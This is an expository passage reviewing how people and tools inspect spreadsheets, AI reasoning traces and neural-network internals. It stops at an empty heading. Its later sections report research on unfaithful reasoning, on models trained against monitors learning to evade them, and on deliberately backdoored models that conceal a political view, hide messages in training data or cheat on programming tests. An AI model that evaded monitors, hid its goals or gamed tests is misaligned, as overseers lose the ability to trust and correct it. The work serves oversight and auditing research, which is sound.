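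In an exercise on bidding to build a lava rock wall, two people work eight hours a day for three days at $10 an hour, so the wages should be =2\*3\*8\*10, or $480. Someone who forgets the crew size writes =3\*8\*10, or $240. With the other costs and the profit margin added, the bid comes to $1,310.40 instead of $1,684.80. An inspector can read the formula as days times hours times pay, find the arithmetic correct and accept it. To notice the mistake, the inspector has to know from a source other than the formula that two people will do the work.

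Panko therefore advises inspectors to understand the requirements before they look at the formulas. The overview meeting in a Fagan inspection serves this purpose, and an experiment by Joseph in 2000 supported its value for spreadsheets, especially those with complex logic. But a builder who has forgotten a cost will also leave it out of their explanation at the meeting. It may be safer for whoever checks the contracts and emails to read them and list what the sheet should contain before opening it. The nearest tested equivalent is the procedure for missing functions in Porter and Votta's experiment.

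### Confidence and performance

Inspectors remember the errors they found and get no feedback about the ones they missed. Finding errors can even make them overconfident. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, cites a study of skilled ships' officers who steered dangerously close to other vessels in a simulator and became more confident in their skill when they avoided a collision.

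The clearest measurements of overconfidence come from people who built spreadsheets rather than inspected them. Panko had 35 students each build an income statement alone. On average they estimated an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. Teams of three estimated 13%, but 27% of the teams had made an error. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked which of those who had worked alone had made no errors, well over half of them raised their hands.

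Part of the problem is that people underestimate how the chance of an error grows with the number of cells. In a second experiment, students put the chance of an error in any one cell at 12.5% on average. For a model with 42 formula cells, that implies a 99.6% chance of at least one error. Yet before they started building, the same students put the chance of an error in a whole spreadsheet at only 49%. After building, when they had presumably caught some mistakes, their estimate fell to 38%.

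A spreadsheet's appearance also affects how much people trust it. Panko's *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?* describes an experiment in which people rated their confidence in four spreadsheets, each either large or small and either tidy or untidy. They were by far the most confident in the large, tidy one, even though a larger spreadsheet has more places for an error.

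Inspectors can do better than this. The 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom, whose median error was zero, were also fairly accurate individually. The middle half of them gave estimates that implied a total number of defects between 25% too low and 21% too high, and the other half were further off. If a module has ten defects and an inspector finds six, estimates in that range would put the number remaining between about one and a half and six, when four actually remain. That is accurate enough to help decide whether to inspect again.

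El Emam and colleagues also cite a 1985 study by Selby in which code readers' estimates of the share of faults they had found correlated strongly (0.79) with the true share. The readers could still have been overconfident, because estimates that were always 20 percentage points too high would correlate perfectly with the true share. The 60 undergraduates in Panko's study, who inspected a spreadsheet rather than code, were overconfident when they worked alone.

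The engineers were judging a familiar kind of code, and they estimated what share of the errors they had found rather than whether any remained. It is therefore reasonable to ask inspectors for this estimate, as long as someone occasionally checks their answers against known errors.

Warnings have reduced overconfidence in experiments, but their effect on accuracy is less certain. Panko told some students how many people had previously made errors on the same task. Before building their spreadsheets, the warned students put their own chance of an error at 56%, compared with 37% for students who got no warning. About seven of 28 warned students got both of their spreadsheets right, compared with two of 27 others. A difference that size could easily be due to chance, though Panko treats it as a real improvement. In a later experiment by Goo, feedback made people less overconfident but did not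 reduce errors by a statistically significant amount.

### Planted errors as a check on inspectors

Besides helping to estimate how many errors remain in a computation, planted errors can measure how well an inspector finds them. Many countries require airports to test screeners this way. Software inserts a false image of a weapon into the X-ray of a traveller's bag, and a screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. Becker and colleagues point out that the false images have so far been used mainly for training and monitoring, although they might also help screeners find real weapons by making weapons seem less rare.

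To test an inspector on a spreadsheet, someone else would plant errors in a copy and keep a list of them. The errors should be of several kinds, including the deletion of an item that appears in the source documents, and few enough that the test resembles ordinary work.

A single test gives only a rough estimate of an inspector's detection rate. An inspector who finds 12 of 20 planted errors scores 60%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they find 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%, so it makes sense to combine results from several inspections before judging anyone.

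Experts in other fields tend to judge their own accuracy well only when they get regular, detailed feedback. Expert bridge players, who analyse each hand, are well calibrated, while blackjack dealers judge the odds of blackjack no better than anyone else. Results on planted errors could give inspectors such feedback. It seems better to report these results after each inspection or each month than to confirm every cell during the inspection, because constant confirmation strengthened the rarity effect. Caruso and colleagues found no such strengthening when results were given after a block of displays, but all of that evidence came from one publication.

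### Signs in an inspection's records

An organiser can look for the following signs by recording what each person opened, when they found each error and which planted errors they missed. Each sign also has an innocent explanation that needs ruling out.

| Cause | Sign in the records | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Selective attention | Cells that nobody opened, or two inspectors' lists with little overlap | The cells were copies, or the inspectors had different assignments |
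| Declining attention | Fewer finds per hour, and more planted errors missed late in the session | The later sheets had fewer or harder errors |
| Rarity | A lower score on planted errors in ordinary work than in a test with many errors | The test was easier, or people tried harder in it |
| Automation bias | A faster pace with the tool, and almost no finds outside its flags | The tool caught nearly everything |
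| No independent idea of the contents | No omissions among the finds, even though inspectors agree closely | The builder left nothing out |
| Overconfidence | An estimated share found well above the share of planted errors found | The planted errors were unusually hard |

The number of errors found per hour is especially easy to misread, because it falls both when an inspector tires and when few errors are left. Planting errors of similar difficulty evenly through the workbook helps to separate the two causes. If an inspector finds eight of ten planted errors in the first hour and four of ten in the second, it is reasonable to suspect fatigue. But even with steady attention, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six, so the organiser should look for the same pattern in other sessions before changing the schedule.

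## Checking a model's reasoning trace

People may read a reasoning trace to check whether the argument is sound, or whether the trace shows what led the model to its answer. A reader with some knowledge of the subject can judge soundness from the trace alone, but finding out what produced the answer usually takes an experiment on the model.

### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

Suppose the workshop organiser gives a model every figure, including the speaker's fee, and mentions that the treasurer hopes for a surplus of 200. The model writes that the costs are 2,800, and that 3,000 less 2,800 leaves 200. Every sentence is correct, but the remark about the treasurer may have pushed the model towards 200, and the trace would read the same either way. To find out, the organiser could run the model several more times, telling it that the treasurer hopes for 700. If the model now tends to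 leave out the speaker's fee and arrive at 700, the remark is influencing the answer, even if no trace mentions it.

A trace can also be faithful and wrong. If a model overlooks the printing, writes that the costs are 2,000 and subtracts that figure, the trace shows exactly how it reached the wrong answer. A trace is sound if its steps are true and follow from one another, whereas its faithfulness depends on whether those steps caused the answer. Judging that requires knowing what the model would have done if something had been different, and readers can learn little about this from a single trace, however closely they read it.

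*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Lanham and colleagues (2023) as evidence that a model's written reasoning need not reflect the computation behind its answer. It also describes a newer benchmark, MonitorBench, in which traces were less revealing when a planted cue mainly changed the final answer than when an added condition changed the steps leading to it. One plausible reason is that a model may need to write out the steps of a long calculation, whereas a cue can affect the answer without appearing in the text. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can produce reasoning that evades the monitor. The rate of unfaithful reasoning measured for one model and task is therefore a poor guide to the rate for others.

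### How often people notice flawed reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 crowd workers read one chain of the model's step-by-step reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They also saw a picture of a social situation, a short description and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. In most of the chains, the researchers had removed a critical step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

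| Planted error | Share of people who flagged an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

The last column, calculated here from the published rates, takes false alarms into account. People who flag chains readily will catch more errors, but they will also flag more sound reasoning. Psychologists separate readiness to flag from the ability to tell flawed from sound with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

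d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For omissions, z(39.4%) is −0.269 and z(15.5%) is −1.015, so d′ is 0.746, or about 0.7.

The formula assumes that every chain arouses some suspicion and that people flag a chain when their suspicion passes a threshold. Flawed chains arouse more suspicion on average, and d′ measures that difference in standard deviations. A reader with a d′ of 0 would flag sound and flawed chains equally often. A reader with a d′ of 0.7 for omissions, shown a sound chain and one with an omission side by side, would pick out the flawed one about 70% of the time. For contradictions and invented details, the figure would be about 85%.

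Readers who lowered their threshold would catch more omissions, but they would also flag many sound chains. With the same sensitivity, they would have to flag about 40% of sound chains to catch 69% of omissions, the share people managed for contradictions. The rarity effect described earlier is mainly a rise in this threshold.

As in the earlier sampling example, false alarms would outnumber correct flags if flawed reasoning were uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 chains had an omission, readers like these would flag about 20 of those 50 and 147 of the 950 sound ones.

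The omissions in this experiment left a gap in the argument that a reader could in principle notice, unlike a fee that nobody mentioned to the model. But some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating, in which case they didn't really overlook a flaw.

### Agreement and confident wording

People were much more likely to flag reasoning when it led to a verdict they would probably reject. For every scenario, Park and colleagues prepared two reasoning chains, one with a verdict that matched the label in their source dataset and one with a verdict that contradicted it.

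| Planted error | Flagged when the verdict matched the label | Flagged when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People flagged more of the flawed chains when the verdict was contradictory, but they also flagged far more of the sound ones, and their d′ was no higher. For omissions, d′ was about 1.3 with a matching verdict and 0.6 with a contradictory one. The 1.3 is uncertain because it depends on the 4% false alarm rate, which probably represents only about four people. Some people who flagged a "sound" chain may also have had a reasonable objection to a moral argument. Still, contradictory verdicts seem to have made people more suspicious in general. If so, readers are most likely to miss flawed reasoning when they like its conclusion.

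People who missed a planted error rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.1 out of 7 on average, almost the same as people who had read a sound chain (4.2). Those who flagged an error averaged 3.3. This comparison can't show whether agreement made people less careful or finding an error made them disagree. Either way, someone who overlooks a flaw has no reason to lower their trust. More than a quarter of the people who read a chain with an omission both missed it and gave a high rating for agreement or trust.

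Confident wording, such as "clearly" and "without doubt", reduced flagging from 47% to 40.5%, while hedged wording raised it slightly, to 50.4%. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection. However, these rates appear to include the sound chains, because they average about 46%, whereas people flagged 58% of flawed chains on average. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to flag anything, which would let more errors through, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

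These results come from crowd workers judging moral scenarios, where people can reasonably disagree. Participants answered one yes-or-no question and did not have to say where the error was, so some may have flagged the right chains for the wrong reasons. The sensitivity figures are some evidence that omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or inventions, but engineers or accountants reading traces about their own work may detect errors at different rates.

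A related test with AI models suggests that the wording of the request matters. The models detected 31% of omissions when asked generally to find errors and 79% when told what kinds of error to look for, with a 20% false alarm rate in both cases. Nobody has repeated this comparison with people reading traces, but the improvement resembles the one Porter and Votta's inspectors gained from assigned reading procedures.

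### Short mathematical traces

What counts as an error is less open to dispute in mathematics. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school-level word problems. Each student judged ten solutions, each four to seven steps long, and nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. Students who read the solutions as plain text judged correctly whether there was an error 73.5% of the time and identified the step containing it 66% of the time.

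The 73.5% is lower than the 90% a student would have scored by marking every solution as wrong without reading any. The 66% is more informative because it is harder to name the right step by luck. Errors were also far more common than they would be in traces from a good current model, which probably made the students more willing to report them.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people read reasoning traces in six formats. The traces averaged about four steps, and some contained a planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. With ordinary step-by-step traces, participants located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the sound traces. When the traces began with an explicit plan, they located 57.1% and wrongly flagged 19.2%. Yet slightly more participants preferred the format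 with the plan.

Each participant judged only one trace per format, so these percentages rest on few judgements. The 95.5% matches 21 out of 22, and the 7.7% matches two out of 26. The difference in locating errors is probably too large to be due to chance, but the difference in false alarms could easily be. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that people check traces most accurately in the format they prefer.

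People who can solve a problem themselves may gain little from reading a model's solution. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test to judge whether a model's answers to competition-style problems were right. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the model's written solution. The difference is about four judgements out of roughly 150 in each condition, so the solutions may not have reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that they helped.

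Zhu and colleagues also used language models as stand-ins for human readers, and found that training can make mistakes harder to catch. They tested the stand-ins on wrong answers to school maths problems that the stand-ins tended to accept without seeing any reasoning. When the stand-ins read one small model's reasoning, they caught 72% of these errors before developers trained the model on preferences between answers, and 60% afterwards. The researchers suggest that this training made wrong solutions more fluent and convincing. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to produce reasoning that was less useful for judging their answers.

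### Long traces and diagrams

The traces in these experiments were a few steps long, whereas a current model may write one as long as a novel. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan et al., 2026) surveyed nine experienced users after each had tried to find the errors in a long trace. Participants complained that such traces were repetitive and poorly organised. They lost track of which earlier statements supported a conclusion, especially when the model revised its reasoning or started again. Some focused on the initial plan, others on the main assumptions or on passages where the model repeated itself. Several had to look facts up elsewhere because the trace contained nothing to check a claim against.

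Self-correction makes it harder to decide what counts as an error. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that models checked a step partway through their reasoning about 19 times per trace and checked a finished answer about six times. The corrected steps were more likely to be right than the ones they replaced, and more likely to contribute to a correct final answer. An inspector who finds a false statement therefore has to read on to see whether the model corrected it, or they would report many errors that no longer matter.

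Errors can also become harder to recognise later in a trace. In Chen and colleagues' study, one participant examined a model's reasoning about a baseball player's statistics. A figure first appeared with a caveat that it was uncertain, then reappeared as fact, though the model had checked nothing in between. Someone who started reading halfway through would have missed the caveat. When a conclusion depends on a fact, it helps to go back to where the fact first appears.

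Chen and colleagues built a program that draws a trace as linked steps and marks suspected errors in red. A mathematics student used it to follow a wrong answer in a 97-step trace back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. Sixteen people tried the program and rated its help in locating errors at 6.25 out of 7, but the researchers did not measure whether they found more errors than they would have in plain text. The program caught 80% of the errors in a set of labelled traces, but only 31% of its flags were right. Given the results with spreadsheet tools, it would be sensible to test whether people stop looking for errors once they have dealt with the red marks.

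Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy, but only on short traces. Students who saw the reasoning as an interactive graph gave the right verdict 85.6% of the time and named the right step 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.5% and 66% for plain text. They were no slower than students who read plain text. The paper reports an identical overall test result for verdicts, steps and response times, which looks like a copying mistake, but its separate comparisons with plain text also favour the interactive formats.

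The graph itself may not explain the improvement, because two other interactive formats, one of them still mostly text, worked nearly as well. All three included a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own colour, which makes it easier to compare a step with the numbers in the problem. Those features would be easy to add to a plain trace. We don't know whether they would help with hundreds of steps, and some of Chen and colleagues' participants found the lines between steps impossible to follow when there were many of them.

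### Expert readers

Few experiments, if any, seem to have scored subject experts on traces with known errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), domain experts classified the errors in models' engineering solutions, which is a different task from finding them.

The nearest evidence comes from a pilot for a study by Yeadon and colleagues, in which six annotators independently read the same 18 solutions to difficult physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error 86% of the time. They agreed on which step contained the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat passages in which the model explored an idea and then dropped it.

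When two readers name different steps as the first error, at least one of them is wrong. Organisers of expert checks should therefore record which step each reader objects to and why, because readers who reach the same verdict may have quite different objections. It would also help to agree beforehand on whether abandoned ideas and repaired mistakes count as errors.

### What a trusted answer does to a check

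A checker who knows the right answer can easily reject traces that reach a wrong one, without following the argument. Yeadon and colleagues studied this with AI monitors, which some oversight plans would use to read other models' reasoning. They collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from three leading models. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. All the errors occurred naturally. Eight models then looked for errors, first without the reference answer and later with an answer that the researchers described as known to be correct.

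The trusted answer seemed to help the monitors catch wrong answers, but not faulty reasoning that led to right ones. Detection rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers. It fell by eight points on the 24 solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning, though a change that small could be chance. The monitors' balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound traces they passed, rose from 64% to 80%, but a program that ignored the reasoning and only compared final answers would have scored 89%.

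Most of those 24 errors were harmless. Some were in passages that the model later repaired or abandoned, some concerned side issues, and some were numerical slips too small to affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the question was whether a frequency goes up or down when a violin player fits a mute. The model's argument was that the amplitude falls, and its answer, "down", happened to be right for the frequency as well. Knowing the answer gave monitors no measurable help in finding errors like these 24. With so few serious flaws, the experiment provides little evidence about how often monitors miss them behind right answers.

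The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false reference answers for the same solutions. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the share of flawed solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor without an answer had correctly identified the faulty step. When given the matching false answer, monitors judged the solution sound in 98 of those cases.

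A false answer that conflicted with a sound solution had the opposite effect, and the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor wrongly blamed a particular step in the reasoning. An overseer reading such a report would see a specific objection that seems to come from careful checking.

False reference answers also occur outside the laboratory. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions from the physics benchmark and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically defective.

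When monitors reconsidered their verdicts after seeing the correct answer, they withdrew some valid objections to faulty reasoning behind right answers. This study did not test human checkers with and without the answer, but Park and colleagues' participants also flagged more of everything when they saw a doubtful verdict. As with software flags, it therefore seems wise to have people write down their objections before they learn the expected answer, and to keep that first list.

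### Predicting which sentences matter

An expert who finds every error in a trace may still not know which parts of it influenced the model. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell by reading the trace. One of its examples is the problem of how many metres James runs per week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The answer is 540.

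Partway through its reasoning, the model writes: "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to say which one of four earlier sentences was crucial to it:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the figures in the problem
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer was C, although B seems the natural choice because it contains the figure of 60 metres. The researchers established this by deleting one earlier sentence at a time, keeping the others in place, and having the model write the next sentence again. Without C, the model began to consider what it should find first instead of stating the length of a sprint. The model always chose its most likely next token, so random variation could not explain the change. Another language model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were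 in meaning, and the researchers counted a score of 2 or less out of 10 as a real change.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions about traces from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. A hint showed how the new sentence would begin after the deletion. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best score was 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a detectable difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

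Pooling everyone's judgement helped a little. The most popular choice was correct on 40% of the questions according to the results section, or 42% according to the abstract. Guessing would do that well on 50 questions only about one time in 70, so the group had some idea of what mattered. Accuracy varied by model, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3-32B. With only 50 questions, a different selection could have produced a noticeably different average.

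### Whether deletion measures reliance fairly

Levy and colleagues conclude that the story people perceive in a trace differs from the process the model follows. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people are bad at predicting what a model will write next if someone removes a sentence. Making that prediction is related to understanding what the model relied on, but it differs in several ways.

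The most important difficulty is repetition. After someone deletes B from the sprint example, the original problem still gives the length of a sprint. The model might have used B before the deletion and the problem afterward. Deleting a sentence tests whether the model needed it when everything else was available, so it can miss reliance on information that appears twice, and reasoning traces contain a lot of repetition.

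Deletion can also detect influences that make no mathematical difference. C tells the model to go step by step, so removing it may change the order in which the model mentions the facts without changing how it uses them. In a clearer example from the test, a model asked for 25% of 16 students writes that 16 divided by 4 is 4. After the researchers delete an earlier sentence announcing the calculation, it starts multiplying 16 by 0.25 instead. The method counts this as a dependency, although both calculations give four students and the difference would hardly matter to someone auditing the result.

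Always choosing the most likely token removes chance, but it can exaggerate small effects. If two continuations are almost equally likely, a trivial deletion can change which one is chosen and produce a completely different sentence. Sampling the sentence many times, both before and after the deletion, would show how much the deletion changed the odds. A deletion can also leave text that reads oddly, and the model may be reacting to that.

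None of this shows that people can tell what a model relied on just by reading its trace. Participants knew the rule for a correct answer, saw a hint and could earn a bonus for scoring well, yet most did little better than chance. Someone who reads a trace and says the model did something because of a particular sentence is making the same kind of prediction, usually without feedback.

A more useful test would change a fact instead of deleting a sentence. In the sprint problem, a tester could change 60 metres to 70 in the trace, but not in the problem, and see whether the final answer changed from 540 to 630. If it did, the model was using the figure in the trace. If the answer stayed at 540, the model may have used the figure in the problem or detected the discrepancy. Changing the figure in the problem as well would help separate those possibilities. Each test covers one fact in one trace,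 so it makes sense to test only the statements that an important decision depends on.

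## Checking a model's internals

When a trace does not show what produced an answer, an overseer can try to examine the computation itself. This is difficult even for models far simpler than a neural network, such as a formula for the price of an apartment.

### A formula with visible coefficients

Seeing how a formula works does not necessarily help people correct its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the sale prices of apartments in one neighbourhood. Most had help from a linear formula. The simpler version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a constant.

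Some participants saw the formula's coefficients along with the predicted price, and others saw only the price. In the first three experiments, the formula had two inputs for some people in each group and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each.

The 1,250 people in the first experiment practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each. They then estimated prices for ten ordinary apartments and two odd ones. The oddest, which the researchers had made up, had three bathrooms but only one bedroom. The formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms without allowing for the single bedroom, so its estimate was much too high.

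People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But on the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

The published test statistics imply a modest effect of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the one who had not seen the coefficients would have made the larger correction about 55% to 60% of the time. For the other odd apartment, which had two bathrooms and one bedroom, people who saw the coefficients did not stay detectably closer to the predicted price, but their own estimates were further from the real price.

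Both groups relied too heavily on the formula when it was wrong. The formula made people more accurate on ordinary apartments, but people without it gave lower prices for the odd apartments than people with it. The researchers measured how far people moved away from a wrong price, not how often they detected the error. Someone could notice the extra bathrooms without knowing how much to subtract for them.

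### Highlighting unusual cases

In the third experiment, people wrote down their own price for every apartment before learning there was a formula. This time, those who saw the coefficients corrected the odd prices as much as the others did.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the change. One was that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. The other was that participants in the first two experiments had to guess the formula's output before giving their own price. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input formula guessed its output well, so they may have started from too high a figure when pricing the odd apartments.

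The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out that guess. People who saw the coefficients still corrected the odd prices less, so the guess can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. With the message, people made larger corrections whether or not they saw the coefficients, and the two groups no longer clearly differed.

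This supports the idea that the coefficients drew attention away from the apartment, though the researchers did not track where people looked. It also supports the earlier advice to have people record their own judgement first, and suggests having software point out unusual cases. The message worked because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, but software would have to identify them itself.

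The researchers had used the coefficients to find the formula's weakness. They could see how much it added for each bathroom, so they knew it would misprice an apartment with too many. They were looking for inputs on which the formula would fail, whereas the participants were trying to price apartments and had not been asked to inspect the formula. An auditor's task is closer to the researchers', so the experiments are better evidence about how people use a transparent model than about how they audit one.

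Few outside researchers, if any, seem to have repeated the apartment task. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a later experiment. It used models that first identify concepts people can name and then base a prediction on those concepts, which users can adjust. Laypeople made more changes when the model was inaccurate, so visible steps don't always make people passive, though the changes weren't necessarily right. Experts in the same research gave the model's predictions little weight and preferred their own intuition.

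### How an auditor uses features

A neural network has no short list of coefficients to read, but people have increasing reason to examine its internals. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Auditors usually work with features, which are patterns in a network's activations that are linked to concepts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to have hidden behaviours. One version expresses scepticism about AI regulation when it discusses specific laws, but does not admit this when asked.

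The auditor first collects activations by running the model on a set of prompts and recording the numbers at one layer for every token. Sheshadri and colleagues used 50 general prompts and the model's fiftieth layer. The prompts matter because some behaviours appear only in particular circumstances. For example, another of their models hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it appears to be generating data for training other models. If no prompt creates that situation, the activations may contain no sign of the behaviour.

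The next step is to split the activations into features. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large catalogue:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the recorded list of numbers, b is a constant list, each d is the pattern for one feature, and each a is that feature's strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. The sum only approximates h, so an auditor who works from the features will miss whatever the sum leaves out.

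Each feature then needs a label. Software typically gathers the passages in which the feature is strongest, and a language model describes what they have in common. This description covers what activates the feature, which may differ from what the feature does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the name "John" to the model's output both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

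The auditor reads the labels and forms a hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues kept the 50 strongest features for each token, so 50 prompts of 20 tokens each would produce 50,000 labels. They used software to discard tokens whose features had no common theme. This makes the list manageable, but it could also remove a concept that people have no word for.

For the model with the hidden view on AI laws, the remaining labels included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. An auditor who notices them can ask the model about AI laws and about laws in other fields, then compare the answers. Auditors can still form a poor hypothesis from helpful labels. Another model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests expect. One of its features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the AI agents doing the audit asked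 general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Finally, the auditor can test the hypothesis by intervening. Adding or subtracting a feature's pattern changes the activations from h to

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength and direction of the change. If subtracting the regulation feature makes the criticism of AI laws disappear, and adding it brings the criticism back, the feature probably helps to produce the behaviour.

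Even a successful intervention can mislead, because the auditor chooses its strength and which output changes to look for. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single pattern that pushed a model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two patterns that each produced one task but produced an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt built these patterns deliberately, so they don't show how often such things occur by accident, but they are a good reason to try several strengths and look for unexpected effects.

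### Single neurons are more readable than researchers believed

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because a network's own neurons seemed unreadable. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. In a small model Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

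Cammarata now thinks most neurons in modern language models are understandable. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if you treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Many neurons that seem to mix topics may have started with one topic and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a neuron's job and how many weak activations one counts. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

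Other research from 2026 broadly supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features from a sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

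In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text makes this a fairly easy test, because most of it is unrelated to the neuron's topic. A description with 95% accuracy could also produce many false alarms if the neuron seldom fires. If the neuron fired in one passage in 1,000, and the description were wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fired, it would make about 50 false predictions of firing for every correct one.

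Some neurons respond to a wide range of text. *DUNE* (2026) describes one that responds to web page styling and conversational prose, and another that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software. These neurons come from a model with 270 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Qwen3-32B, and the paper presents only three, as illustrations. The findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Shone and Dunlap, since a neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still add only one concept at a time, as the "John" neuron does.

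### Why readable parts do not make a checkable whole

Even if every neuron had a clear label, a person could not read all the neurons that matter. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the relevant activations in one model, and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%.

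Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Someone reading one neuron a second would need 79 hours, or two working weeks, to read the 286,000 neurons for a single token. That is about the number of formulas in 130 average workbooks from the Enron files.

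These counts cover the neurons needed to preserve nearly all of a model's predictions. An auditor with a narrower question may need far fewer, and Arora and colleagues built a method for tracing the neurons behind a particular behaviour. But the auditor has to know which behaviour to trace, and the most important problems to find are often ones that nobody suspects.

An auditor also learns little from labels about how the parts work together. In the workshop budget, a treasurer could know what every cell means and still not notice that the total left out the printing. An auditor can likewise miss an error in a network where each neuron does something sensible but the combination gives a wrong answer. Because nobody has specified a model's inner steps, an auditor can often tell what a neuron adds but not whether it should add it.

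Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so each was readable. But if an auditor found and corrected one neuron contributing to a false answer, the others might well still produce that answer.

Some researchers have also moved from seeking complete descriptions to asking narrower questions. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking networks down into understandable parts, but now gives more attention to work that could improve safety within 18 months.

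### Audits by human teams

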